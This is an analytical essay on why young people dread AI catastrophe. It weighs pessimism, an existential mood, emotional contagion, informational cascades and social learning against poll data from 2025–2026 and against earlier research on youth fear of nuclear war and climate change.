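The polls support the claim that young people are pessimistic, but only about money, politics and the state of the country. Someone can expect to be poorer than her parents without ever having considered human extinction.

Billet and colleagues' results fit the claim that people's general outlook affects how they see each danger, but differences between political parties give a reason to doubt that it determines their view of AI. In Harvard's 2025 poll, 84 percent of young Democrats and 27 percent of young Republicans said the country was on the wrong track, a gap of 57 points. The gap was only 7 points when they were asked about AI, which 66 percent of the Democrats and 59 percent of the Republicans saw as a threat to their job prospects. Much of the 57-point gap must reflect opinions of the president, so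 "wrong track" is a poor measure of pessimism about the future.

The split is even sharper for extinction. Among adults of all ages in YouGov's poll, 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change and 12 percent picked AI, compared with 12 and 18 percent of Republicans. If general pessimism caused both fears, Democrats should have worried more than Republicans about AI too, although respondents could pick only three answers, which may have hidden some of their worry about AI.

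The link from belief to distress is the weakest part of the argument, because young people can evidently expect terrible things of the world without being distressed themselves. *Rise amid the global uncertainty and chaos*, a study of young adults in Malaysia, found that threats close to home, such as money trouble and family pressure, were consistently associated with poorer wellbeing, while global threats often had no significant effect. *Development and Validation of the War Worry Scale (WWS)* found that young Italians who worried more about war were also more anxious, depressed and pessimistic about the future, but the correlations were not particularly large.

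#### Several gloomy beliefs, each with its own evidence

Someone who is pessimistic about everything may still have good reasons. A student can be pessimistic about housing because she has seen the rents, about war because her country has been fighting one, and about AI because leading researchers have warned about it. Her general pessimism would then consist of these separate conclusions, so it wouldn't explain why she reached them.

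One belief can also support several gloomy conclusions. Selker reports that only 15 percent of young Americans usually trust the government to do the right thing. If a student has good reason to think that governments handle hard problems badly, she should raise her estimates of the risk from climate change, war and AI. Her fears would then be correlated, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a pessimistic mood.

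Moderate estimates can also add up to a bleak outlook. If someone gives each of five unrelated disasters a 10 percent chance, their estimates imply a 41 percent chance that at least one will happen (1 − 0.9⁵). They may say that something terrible could well happen in their lifetime while believing that AI probably won't cause a catastrophe.

But a pessimist can find evidence in the news for almost any gloomy belief. A better test is whether she notices when things improve. American high school students' mental health has improved since 2021, for example. Researchers could ask gloomy students whether it has got better or worse, along with questions about other trends, some good and some bad. Students who answered "worse" every time would probably be judging by their outlook, while those who got most of the answers right would be harder to dismiss. Researchers could then check which group feared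 AI more.

### An existential mood

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, describes an "existential mood" in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026). This is a mood of the times that comes from what people take for granted about whether humanity could die out, how likely that is, whether it is becoming more likely, whether it could happen soon, and what would cause it. This interpretation doesn't depend on a person's reasons or temperament.

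According to Torres, nearly everyone assumed humanity was indestructible for most of Western history, and Christianity made its extinction almost unthinkable. This began to change in the 19th century. In the 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. A sense of inevitable doom spread among intellectuals, and in 1895 H. G. Wells brought it to a wider public with *The Time Machine*.

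On this reading, a student born in 2006 may have grown up assuming that humanity could destroy itself within her lifetime. She may assume this without having weighed the evidence or being gloomy about her own prospects. When she hears that AI might kill everyone, she finds it believable because she already accepted that something might.

Such a mood can have a sound basis even if most people who share it couldn't explain it. Few of Wells' readers could have explained thermodynamics, but the physicists were right. However, the physicists were talking about the very distant future, whereas a student who fears AI is afraid of dying young.

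A mood of the times should affect people of all ages. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, young and old adults were about equally concerned that AI would end the human race, which fits that explanation better than the idea that the young are especially gloomy. But the explanation is vague enough to fit many other results. If young adults had been twice as concerned, the explanation could still have been that they had never known any other mood. A general mood also can't explain why Leila loses sleep over AI when Owen, who grew up in the same years and puts the risk four times as high, does not.

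## How fear of AI passes from person to person

Another difference between Leila and Owen is that two of Leila's friends send her frightening clips about AI at midnight, and nobody sends Owen any. Part of her dread may therefore come from her friends rather than from her beliefs, temperament or outlook. But people can pass on good reasons as well as moods, so it matters whether her friends are giving her reasons, a mood or both.

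### Contagion, learning and following the crowd

Jonas, Priya and Sam are invented teenagers who come to fear AI because of other people.

Fear of AI can spread by emotional contagion. Jonas, sixteen, shares a room with a brother who has become frightened of AI. The brother paces, groans at his phone and has stopped making plans. Within weeks Jonas feels uneasy whenever anyone mentions AI, but he can't say what it might do.

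Priya, fifteen, comes to fear AI through social learning. At first she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 1 percent. Then she reads that a safety researcher at a leading AI company puts it above 10 percent. She decides that he probably knows more than she does and raises her estimate to 5 percent, which frightens her.

*Following the crowd* means adopting a belief, or at least voicing it, because many people nearby seem to hold it. For example, Sam, seventeen, is in a group chat where everyone jokes that there is no point revising because AI will kill them all before the results come out. Sam has no opinion but joins in. Nobody disagrees, so Sam eventually assumes the fear has some basis.

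Only Jonas came to fear AI without a reason. Priya trusts an expert, which is a good reason if she chose the expert well. Sam has a weak reason, which is that so many classmates are unlikely to all be wrong. Sam also wants to fit in, but that is only a reason to say that AI is dangerous, not to believe it.

Agreement among many people can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained why in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose 31 students say in turn whether AI is a serious danger. Each has privately read something that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. If the first two students agree, the third should give the same answer even if her own reading points the other way, because their two answers together outweigh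 it. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the last 29 answers add no evidence.

If students toss a coin whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the class has about a 25 percent chance of settling on the wrong answer, hardly better than one student's 30 percent. If they had all written their answers down in secret, the majority would have been wrong about 1 percent of the time. None of these students is anxious or foolish, but all 31 may end up frightened because of evidence that only two of them had.

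### What researchers know about contagion

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Comparison groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

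People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and very slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by similarly tiny amounts. The largest effect was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which means the hidden posts accounted for roughly 0.01 percent of the variation in how people wrote. The researchers argued that an effect this small still matters on a network of Facebook's size, where it could change hundreds of thousands of posts a day.

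Most critics objected that Facebook had not asked its users for informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this. Others doubted that the experiment measured emotion. The software counted words, so it would have scored "not happy" as positive. People may also write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends seem low, and nobody asked the users how they felt. Even if their feelings did change, some of the posts must have contained bad news, which gave readers a reason to be sad.

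The effect on Leila could be much larger. Facebook hid some ordinary posts for a week, but her friends have spent months sending her the most frightening clips they can find.

Psychologists have studied how friends like these *co-ruminate*, which means they repeatedly go over the same problems, guess at what might go wrong and dwell on how bad it feels. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007), in *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*, followed 813 American pupils, from third to ninth grade, for about six months. Both girls and boys who co-ruminated more came to feel closer to their friends, but only the girls became more anxious and depressed. Pupils who were already anxious or depressed also tended to co-ruminate more later on, so each can increase the other.

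The pupils were discussing their own problems, not AI. But AI catastrophe seems well suited to this kind of conversation, since two friends can speculate about it for hours without finding out who is right. If talking about it also brings them closer, they have a reason to do it again. The friends do exchange reasons, so co-rumination isn't pure contagion. But they repeat the same reasons each time, and hearing an argument again shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

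Messages can also become more alarming as people pass them on. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about either nuclear power, a frightening subject, or food additives, a milder one. Each person then wrote a message for the next person in a chain. The messages became more negative as they moved down the chain, especially those about nuclear power. Showing people the original balanced text again did not correct this. A teenager at the end of such a chain may be reasoning soundly from a distorted message.

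However, contact with frightened people doesn't frighten everyone. In the Chicago Sun-Times column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg mentions one neighbour who confided how worried she was and another who was storing freeze-dried food. Steinberg joked about it and asked a chatbot how AI would kill everyone.

#### Talk about mental health

Friends and schools may also teach young people how to interpret a worry they already have. In *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?*, Foulkes and Andrews (2023) propose that awareness efforts help some people recognise a real disorder but lead others to see ordinary distress as one. Someone who starts to think of herself as ill may then avoid things that worry her and watch herself for symptoms, which can make her feel worse. Foulkes and Andrews call this the prevalence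 inflation hypothesis and present it as something for researchers to test.

A student who feels uneasy after reading about AI might see a video about "AI anxiety", decide that she has it, and begin to check each morning whether it is still there. The hypothesis could explain why her unease lasted and why she described it as a condition, but not why she was uneasy about AI in the first place. It also doesn't easily explain why American students have reported fewer symptoms every year since 2022, even though people still talk about mental health.

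### The warnings of September 2026

If fear spreads between people, it should rise after a sudden burst of public alarm. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was staying at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

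The story spread within days, according to SmarterArticles. The Guardian published an analysis on 9 September. On 12 September Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. The same day Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and he soon called such fears a hoax.

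By 17 September the warnings had reached the website of a local television station in Norfolk, Virginia, which published *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). According to its summary, people in the industry say that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade." That sentence omits Hubinger's odds, so a teenager who saw only the summary would learn that insiders were alarmed, but not that Hubinger's estimate allows for a nearly 90 percent chance of surviving the decade.

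#### Polls before and after

To show that the warnings made people more afraid, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after them. Most of the polls don't allow this comparison:

| Subject | Before the warnings | After the warnings | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026: about the same as in September | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: 53% expect more harm than good | Yes |
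| Concern about human survival | YouGov, April 2026: 45% concerned AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: 73% concerned AI could threaten survival | No |
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | SmarterArticles on the Yahoo News poll, October 2025: 53% somewhat or very likely | The Express Tribune on the Politico poll, September 2026: 63% at least a moderate risk | No |

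Whether the Politico poll shows a rise in belief in extinction depends on which answers are counted. SmarterArticles concludes from it that belief "rose on cue." Public First ran the poll online among 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon resigned. It found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 53 percent who called the destruction of humanity likely in October 2025. But according to The Express Tribune, 26 percent saw only a moderate risk, and they may not think extinction likely. Without them, the figure is 37 percent, and belief appears to have fallen by 16 points.

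Concern can also change considerably without a dramatic week. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46 percent of adults were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs, and by April 2026 it was 45 percent. The 2023 poll let people answer that this outcome was impossible, and 10 percent did, so it is not perfectly comparable with the later polls either. Still, concern rose nine points between the two later polls, both taken before Coxon's resignation.

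On the one question with matching wording, Quinnipiac University Poll found at the end of September that 53 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which it describes as little changed since March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, reports growing concern, as does YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings. Both YouGov articles are about AI in general, not extinction specifically.

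These results may not conflict, because people judge AI's effect on their own lives separately from its effect on society. In YouGov's April poll, 44 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society and 30 percent expected it to be bad for them personally. A warning that AI threatens humanity could raise the first figure without changing the second, even though extinction would affect respondents personally too.

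A pure comparison would be difficult even with identical questions, because a poll taken afterwards would measure the effect of everything that happened that month. On 3 September, two members of Congress had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and there was also news about AI agents misbehaving.

#### Whether the young became more afraid

The published results don't show how the warnings affected young people. The Express Tribune reports that concern in the Politico poll extended across age groups, but gives no figures for them. McClain and Park found a sharp rise in general concern among adults under 30, but it had already happened by June, more than two months before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused it.

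In April, 43 percent of under-30s told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race. YouGov could repeat the question, but with about 280 people in that age group each time, the margin of error for the change would be around 11 points. Concern would have to reach about 54 percent before anyone could be confident that it had risen. None of these polls includes minors, who may have heard about Coxon mostly through friends and short videos.

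### Why a rise would not settle the matter

Even a clear rise in fear among the young would fit both contagion and social learning. When someone who builds AI says he is frightened, his fear can spread to the listener, but it is also evidence about the danger. He has seen systems that the public hasn't, and most people don't give up a well-paid job without a serious reason. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

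Who becomes more afraid depends on whether fear spreads by contagion or by learning. Suppose three students trust Hubinger's judgment as much as their own, treat his figure as 10 percent, and average the two estimates. Priya, who started at 1 percent, should move to 5.5 percent. Leila, who started at 10, should stay there. A student who started at 30 should come down to 20 and might become less afraid. If all three become equally frightened, they are responding to Hubinger's alarm rather than his estimate.

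A person's trust in the speaker should matter too. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about half of adults thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing has no reason to raise their estimate of the risk. If those people became as frightened as everyone else, contagion would be the better explanation.

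Repeated news coverage offers another test of whether a fear is a considered belief. Ten stories about one resignation are still one piece of evidence, so a student who has read the first should learn little from the other nine. If her fear grows with every story, she is reacting to something in the coverage other than new information.

Researchers could also see what lasts. They could ask students for their estimate of the risk and their level of distress every few weeks after a burst of warnings:

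- If the distress fades but the estimate stays where it was, much of the distress probably came from the alarm itself.
- If both fade and nothing reassuring has happened, the higher estimate may only have reflected the student's mood.
- If both last until new evidence arrives, that fits a considered belief.

The pattern in which only distress fades is the hardest to interpret, because people get used to dangers they still believe in. Someone who lives beside a volcano, for example, doesn't stay terrified for years. It would help to run an experiment in which half the students watch Coxon's interview and the other half read a transcript. The words would be identical, so any extra fear among those who watched would come mainly from his face and voice. Some of that extra fear could still come from learning, because a frightened face makes a speaker seem more sincere.

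### Whether the insiders caught it from each other

Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, thinks the fear was spreading among people who predict doom before it reached the public. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) calls Coxon's claim preposterous and suggests that he absorbed it from these people. Hamiel argues that they keep encountering others who predict doom, and then make more extreme claims because those get attention. Hamiel also argues that films about killer robots make the idea feel familiar, and that people mistake this familiarity for understanding. Hamiel advises asking anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and says the answer is usually "nothing but vibes."

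If this is right, a student who counts frightened insiders makes the same mistake as Sam. Twenty researchers who have talked each other into the same fear may provide little more evidence than the first two did. Coxon's report that many colleagues were frightened would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

But people who work together also see the same evidence, which could make them agree without any contagion. Worried people may also choose to work at companies like Anthropic, which would then have many worried employees even if nobody there influenced anyone else. Hamiel's own example fits this explanation. He finds Hubinger's estimate unsurprising because Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, so Hubinger probably didn't catch the fear at Anthropic.

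Hamiel also argues that AI companies like talk of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful. This could be true of some executives, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about contagion, since a person who is only advertising hasn't caught any fear. It also doesn't explain Coxon well, because he had left the company and accused it of acting irresponsibly.

Researchers could test the bubble theory by asking new employees at AI companies for their estimate of the risk on their first day and again each year, and asking similar people who took jobs elsewhere the same question. Hamiel would have a strong case if estimates rose more at the AI companies, and rose most among employees with frightened colleagues. The case would be stronger still if those employees had no better access to the evidence than calmer colleagues in other teams.

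### The split between liberals and conservatives

YouGov found that 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. In 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The polls covered adults of all ages, and the comparison spans three years, so it doesn't measure the effect of the September warnings.

Other research has found smaller divisions or none. Clearer Thinking found that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), reporting on an October 2025 survey, describes AI as an issue that had not polarised Americans. When YouGov asked early in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least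 a moderate risk. In October, the Associated Press reported that people in both parties worried about AI.

The widest gap between the parties is in the YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks from AI very serious. Trump had dismissed the warnings a few days earlier, but the poll is weak evidence that Republicans followed him, because the question covered all of AI's risks and the gap might have been just as wide in August.

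General anxiety does not easily explain a split like YouGov's. If liberals were simply more anxious people, they should also have been more concerned in 2023, but they were slightly less concerned then. For anxiety to explain the change, their temperament would have to have shifted a great deal in three years.

Pessimism about the future is a better explanation, because many liberals have had a bleaker view of the country since Trump returned to office. But it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because then the most extreme answers should also have come mainly from Trump's opponents. Landymore reports that the 17 percent who thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

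The split also counts against the simplest version of the considered-belief explanation, in which people look at AI's progress and draw their own conclusions, because liberals and conservatives saw the same progress. But most people depend on others to interpret that progress, and *Public Attitudes on AI* found that partisans differed in how much they trusted scientists. If a liberal student trusts researchers more than a conservative student does, she has more reason to change her mind when they both hear the same warning. Although at least one of them is trusting the wrong people, both may be learning sensibly from the people they trust.

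Following the crowd would produce the same result, since a student may become worried because people on her political side are worried, or stay calm because only the other side seems upset. Researchers could distinguish this from learning from experts by showing people the same warning attributed to different speakers. If liberals respond most to a scientist, whatever the scientist's politics, they are probably learning from expertise. If they respond to any Democrat and ignore any Republican, they are following their side.

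Contagion can also explain the political split if people mostly spend time with others who share their politics. But it can explain almost any pattern of this kind, so the split is poor evidence for it. The case for contagion among the young would be stronger if liberals under 30 had become much more afraid than liberals over 65, who may share their politics but not their videos and group chats. YouGov's April poll found young and old adults about equally concerned, so it gives no sign of such a gap.

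### Parents

Children may pick up the fear from a parent. Shammas describes Molly Kinder, the mother who stopped in the street while reading the September warnings, as a former think-tank researcher who had started an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs. Kinder already knew that AI could disrupt society, but that morning, having just hugged her four-year-old goodbye, she "immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said.

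A four-year-old can't follow an argument about superintelligence but can notice that a parent is upset, so any fear the child picked up would be emotional contagion. A fifteen-year-old can ask what is wrong, and the parent may give a warning and a reason while looking frightened. A teenager whose mother works on AI also has some reason to treat her fear as evidence of danger.

Experiments show that parents can pass on anxiety in the short term. In *The effects of parental modeling of anxious behaviors and cognitions in school-aged children*, Burstein and Ginsburg (2010) trained parents to act either anxious or relaxed before their children took a spelling test. The 25 children, aged 8 to 12, felt more anxious and wanted more strongly to avoid the test when their parents had acted anxious. The study was small, and it doesn't show whether the anxiety would have lasted through the day. Parents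 acting anxious also said worried things about the test, so the children may have concluded that it would be hard.

Anxious parents and children may also be alike because they share genes. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety* (Eley et al., 2015) tested this by studying Swedish twins and their teenage children. A child shares as many genes with a parent's identical twin as with the parent. If genes explained the resemblance, the child should be about as similar in anxiety to that aunt or uncle as to the parent. The study found that living with an anxious parent mattered, and it found little sign of a genetic effect. It could not rule out that anxious teenagers also make their parents anxious.

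Fear of AI may also pass from child to parent, since a teenager often sees the frightening video first. No study seems to have measured whether fear of AI catastrophe passes between parents and children in either direction. Researchers could question parents and teenagers separately, several times a year, about how likely they think a catastrophe is and how often the thought upsets them. If a teenager became more upset after a parent did, without having changed her own estimate or knowing the parent's, she probably caught the fear from the parent. She would have learned the fear rather than caught it if she had first adopted the parent's estimate and could say why she trusted it.

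## What research on nuclear and climate fear found

Ursell Austin, a 16-year-old from Oakland, California, told a congressional committee in 1983, "I think about the bomb just about every day now." She had first heard about nuclear bombs from a television programme on Hiroshima, and her schools had never mentioned them, according to Education Week. She wanted to have children but thought she would be afraid for them too.

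Adults argued about teenagers who feared nuclear war much as they now argue about those who fear AI. Some thought the teenagers had understood a real danger, and others thought campaigners had frightened them. The same argument later began over climate change. Researchers have studied fear of nuclear war and of climate change in large groups of young people, and followed some of those who feared nuclear war into adulthood.

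### How common fear of nuclear war was

Escalona (1964) asked 311 American children aged 10 to 17 what they expected of the future, without mentioning war, and 70 percent brought up war or peace. Researchers then largely dropped the subject until the late 1970s, when John Mack and William Beardslee, two psychiatrists at Harvard Medical School, gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore. Their results, published in 1982, showed that in the last of the three samples, most students thought a nuclear war was possible and a substantial minority thought it likely.

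The study had serious weaknesses, most of which Beardslee (1986) acknowledged in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*. The researchers didn't choose the schools systematically. They asked only about nuclear matters, so the students knew what the study was about, and they never asked students to compare this worry with others. One question was what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, and hardly anyone would answer that by mentioning other worries, such as exams or a parent's health.

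Later researchers either asked about the subject among other worries, so that it didn't stand out, or let young people name their own worries. Most of the results below come from Beardslee's review. The last is from Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, who questioned Finnish teenagers just before the 1991 Gulf War (*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, 2004).

| Who answered | What researchers asked | Result |
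|---|---|---|
| 6,851 Finns aged 12–18, early 1980s | Name your three main fears | 81% named war |
| Over 1,000 Toronto students, 1984 | Name your three greatest worries | 51% named war or peace |
| 356 Chicago high school juniors, 1983–84 | What problems does the world face? | About 20% named nuclear war or energy |
| 913 Californians aged 11–19, 1983 | Rate 20 worries | 58% were worried about nuclear war, which came third |
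| The same Toronto students | How often do you feel fear or anxiety about nuclear war? | 8% almost every day |
| 626 Finns aged 15–19, 1990–91 | How often did you fear nuclear war in the past four weeks? | 27.5% of girls and 13.7% of boys at least weekly |

In Toronto, half the students named war as a major worry, but only about one in twelve felt afraid almost every day. In a YouGov poll, 43 percent of American adults under 30 said they were concerned about extinction. If fear of AI is similar, far fewer of them would dread AI.

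The best record of change over time comes from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of American high school seniors. Each year from 1976 to 1982, it covered between 16,000 and 19,000 students at about 130 schools. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7 to 31 percent, and the increase among girls was similarly large. In 1976, 23 percent of boys and 20 percent of girls agreed or mostly agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime. By 1982, the figures were 35 and 36 percent.

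*The Children Against Nukes*, a 1984 opinion piece in Crisis Magazine, blamed the rise in nuclear fear on the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, which it accused of using fear as an organising tool. This is roughly the contagion explanation. But Americans' sense that war was close had peaked in 1982 and was already falling by the autumn of 1983, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023). If publicity alone had caused the fear, that autumn should have made it much worse. In October, the astronomer Carl Sagan introduced tens of millions of magazine readers to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the Earth. In November, 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack.

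*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that seniors tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not imminent, rather than become fatalistic. That view let them stay calm while still believing that a war would be as terrible as Carl Sagan said.

### Whose children were afraid

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, thought his colleagues had mistaken the fears of some privileged children for the fears of all children. He told The Harvard Crimson (1984) that he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times. Some well-off children feared the bomb, but Black children he knew in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. Coles also suspected that reporters and researchers who interviewed children the morning after a frightening film were too quick to believe what they heard.

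The surveys mostly contradict Coles on class. In 1982, high school seniors who weren't planning to go to college gave more pessimistic answers than those who were, and 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, found similar answers across economic backgrounds. About a quarter of the students expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. In Toronto, the students who were afraid every day tended to come from poorer families. Beardslee also pointed out that Coles hadn't explained how he chose the children he interviewed or the ones he wrote about.

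Coles may still have been right about what poorer children thought about from day to day. A boy who says on a questionnaire that he expects a nuclear war may never raise the subject himself, because he has more pressing troubles. Escalona let children bring up war themselves and found that poorer ones mostly did so less often. The best-known young people who fear an AI catastrophe, such as Blair at MIT, also come from a narrow group. A survey question about extinction could make the fear look evenly spread among young people even if only some of them think about it much.

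Coles also objected to how some of his colleagues explained children's calm as denial. They treated fear as evidence that the bomb was harming children and calm as evidence of suppressed fear, so no child's answer could count against their theory. Still, some calm students may have given up. In Toronto, students who said they weren't afraid at all expressed the most helplessness and had the least interest in planning their futures.

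### Concern and despair

In *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed the surveys of seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that "nuclear anxiety" was two things: frequent worry about nuclear war, or *nuclear concern*, and the belief that humanity would probably be annihilated, or *nuclear despair*. Seniors who worried often were hardly more likely than others to despair.

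Concerned students were more interested in government and other social issues and more willing to take part in politics. Despairing students were more likely to have low self-esteem and signs of poor mental health. Powell quotes the researchers' finding that these students tended to feel "worthless, alienated from their communities, and dissatisfied with life".

Among these students, belief in annihilation went with poor mental health and frequent worry did not, though one might expect worry to reflect an anxious temperament and the belief to reflect thought. Students who already felt worthless may have found it easy to agree that everything would end badly, which fits the pessimism explanation. But more than a third of seniors agreed with the statement about annihilation in 1982, too many for all of them to have been unwell.

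The distinction between expecting annihilation and worrying about it also affects the argument about class. Much of the evidence against Coles concerns expectation, whereas he was describing children preoccupied with the bomb. If expectation and worry are barely correlated, poorer students could have despaired more without worrying more. Beardslee's report that the surveys also found few class differences in worry is a stronger reply to Coles.

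Someone with AI dread is often distressed and also has catastrophe in mind, so she may resemble both the politically active students, who worried often, and the unhappy ones, who expected doom. A single score combining frequency of worry with expectation of doom would mix the two groups' answers. That score might show almost no link with mental health, even if despair alone had a strong one.

### What happened to those who feared nuclear war

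When Beardslee wrote his review in 1986, no study had shown that the nuclear threat was making young people mentally ill, and nobody had done a large study to find out. Some evidence suggested that worry was healthy. In the Californian survey, the most worried students had better self-esteem and were better adjusted than the rest. They had also talked more with their parents about nuclear war and were more hopeful that people could prevent it.

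The Finnish study is less reassuring. Five years later, 24 percent of the teenagers who hadn't feared nuclear war in the four weeks before they answered had signs of a common mental disorder, compared with 42 percent of those who had feared it at least once a week. Anxious teenagers were more likely to have problems later anyway, so Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for trait anxiety and for immature ways of coping, such as blaming others. Weekly fear was still associated with twice the odds of a disorder, which is less than twice the risk. Doubling the odds would raise a 24 percent risk to about 39 percent.

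An anxious temperament predicted later illness more strongly than fear did. After the same kind of adjustment, the odds of illness were about four and a half times as high for the teenagers with the highest trait anxiety as for those with the lowest. But temperament, as the researchers measured it, did not explain the whole link between fear and later illness. The fear may have contributed to the illness, or it may have been an early sign of a vulnerability that the anxiety questionnaire missed. The researchers excluded anyone who had already used mental health services, but some of the remaining teenagers may already have been unwell without seeking help.

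Activism may also have affected frightened teenagers' later mental health. *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011) followed Germans who were about 14 in 1985 for 21 years. Those who had thought the threat of nuclear war was high but hadn't been active in the peace movement had worse mental health in their mid-thirties than those who had been active. This doesn't prove that activism protected anyone, because the activists already worried less about their own lives at 14 and may have been better off from the start.

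Fear of nuclear war has returned since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and surveys again link it to distress. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that Czech university students who feared nuclear war more had higher scores for depression and on the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. Their fear was only weakly related to how often they followed news of the war. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults three weeks after the invasion and found that those more afraid of nuclear war had higher odds of probable depression. The German survey on AI cites a correlation of 0.64 between general anxiety and fear of war. The two therefore share 41 percent of their variation, over three times as much as general anxiety shares with AI anxiety.

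There is less evidence on whether people's fear of nuclear war depended on how likely they thought it was. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of 116 American adults, found that people's feelings about the threat depended partly on how likely they thought a war was and whether they believed citizens could help prevent one. The sample was small and unusually well educated, but the study measured both people's probability estimates and their feelings about the same catastrophe, which researchers have rarely done for AI.

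Young people who knew more about nuclear war still feared it. In 1983 Eric Chivian and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 293 young people at two Soviet summer camps, nearly all of whom had taken part in official peace education. They had learned about nuclear war earlier than American teenagers and knew more about it. Almost 90 percent found the prospect disturbing, and they were more pessimistic than the Americans about surviving a war. But 75 percent thought one could be prevented, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. The Soviet government had its own reasons for teaching them that peace was possible, so knowledge may not be what made them hopeful.

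### Whether young people think climate change has doomed humanity

Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Fifty-six percent agreed that "humanity is doomed", which was the result newspapers repeated most often.

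That wording makes the result hard to interpret. "Doomed" could mean that everyone will die, or only that life will get much harder. The statement had no date, so someone thinking of the year 3000 could agree. People were also asked whether climate change made them think each of seven things, and all seven were bleak. The others included that the future was frightening and that people had failed to take care of the planet. Someone who has just said yes to both may say yes again out of habit. The survey had no statement for people who thought humanity would suffer badly but survive.

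Monitoring the Future's statement about annihilation was much clearer, because it specified an event, a probability and a deadline. In 1982, most of the seniors agreed with a more hopeful statement, that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again. The 56 percent who chose "doomed" were probably expressing a mixture of fear, anger and belief, and only some of them can have meant extinction.

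The answers on worry and daily life are more informative about distress, though respondents judged for themselves how much climate change affected them. The answers also came from both minors and young adults, while most research on climate anxiety covers only adults.

### How much climate anxiety overlaps with general anxiety

*A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies in which most participants were aged 18 to 29. Most participants were university students, and about 63 percent were women. Eco-anxiety (anxiety about climate change or other environmental damage) correlated at 0.34 with general anxiety, 0.30 with stress and 0.29 with depression. Eco-anxiety and general anxiety therefore share about 12 percent of their variation, the same as the figure for AI anxiety among German adults.

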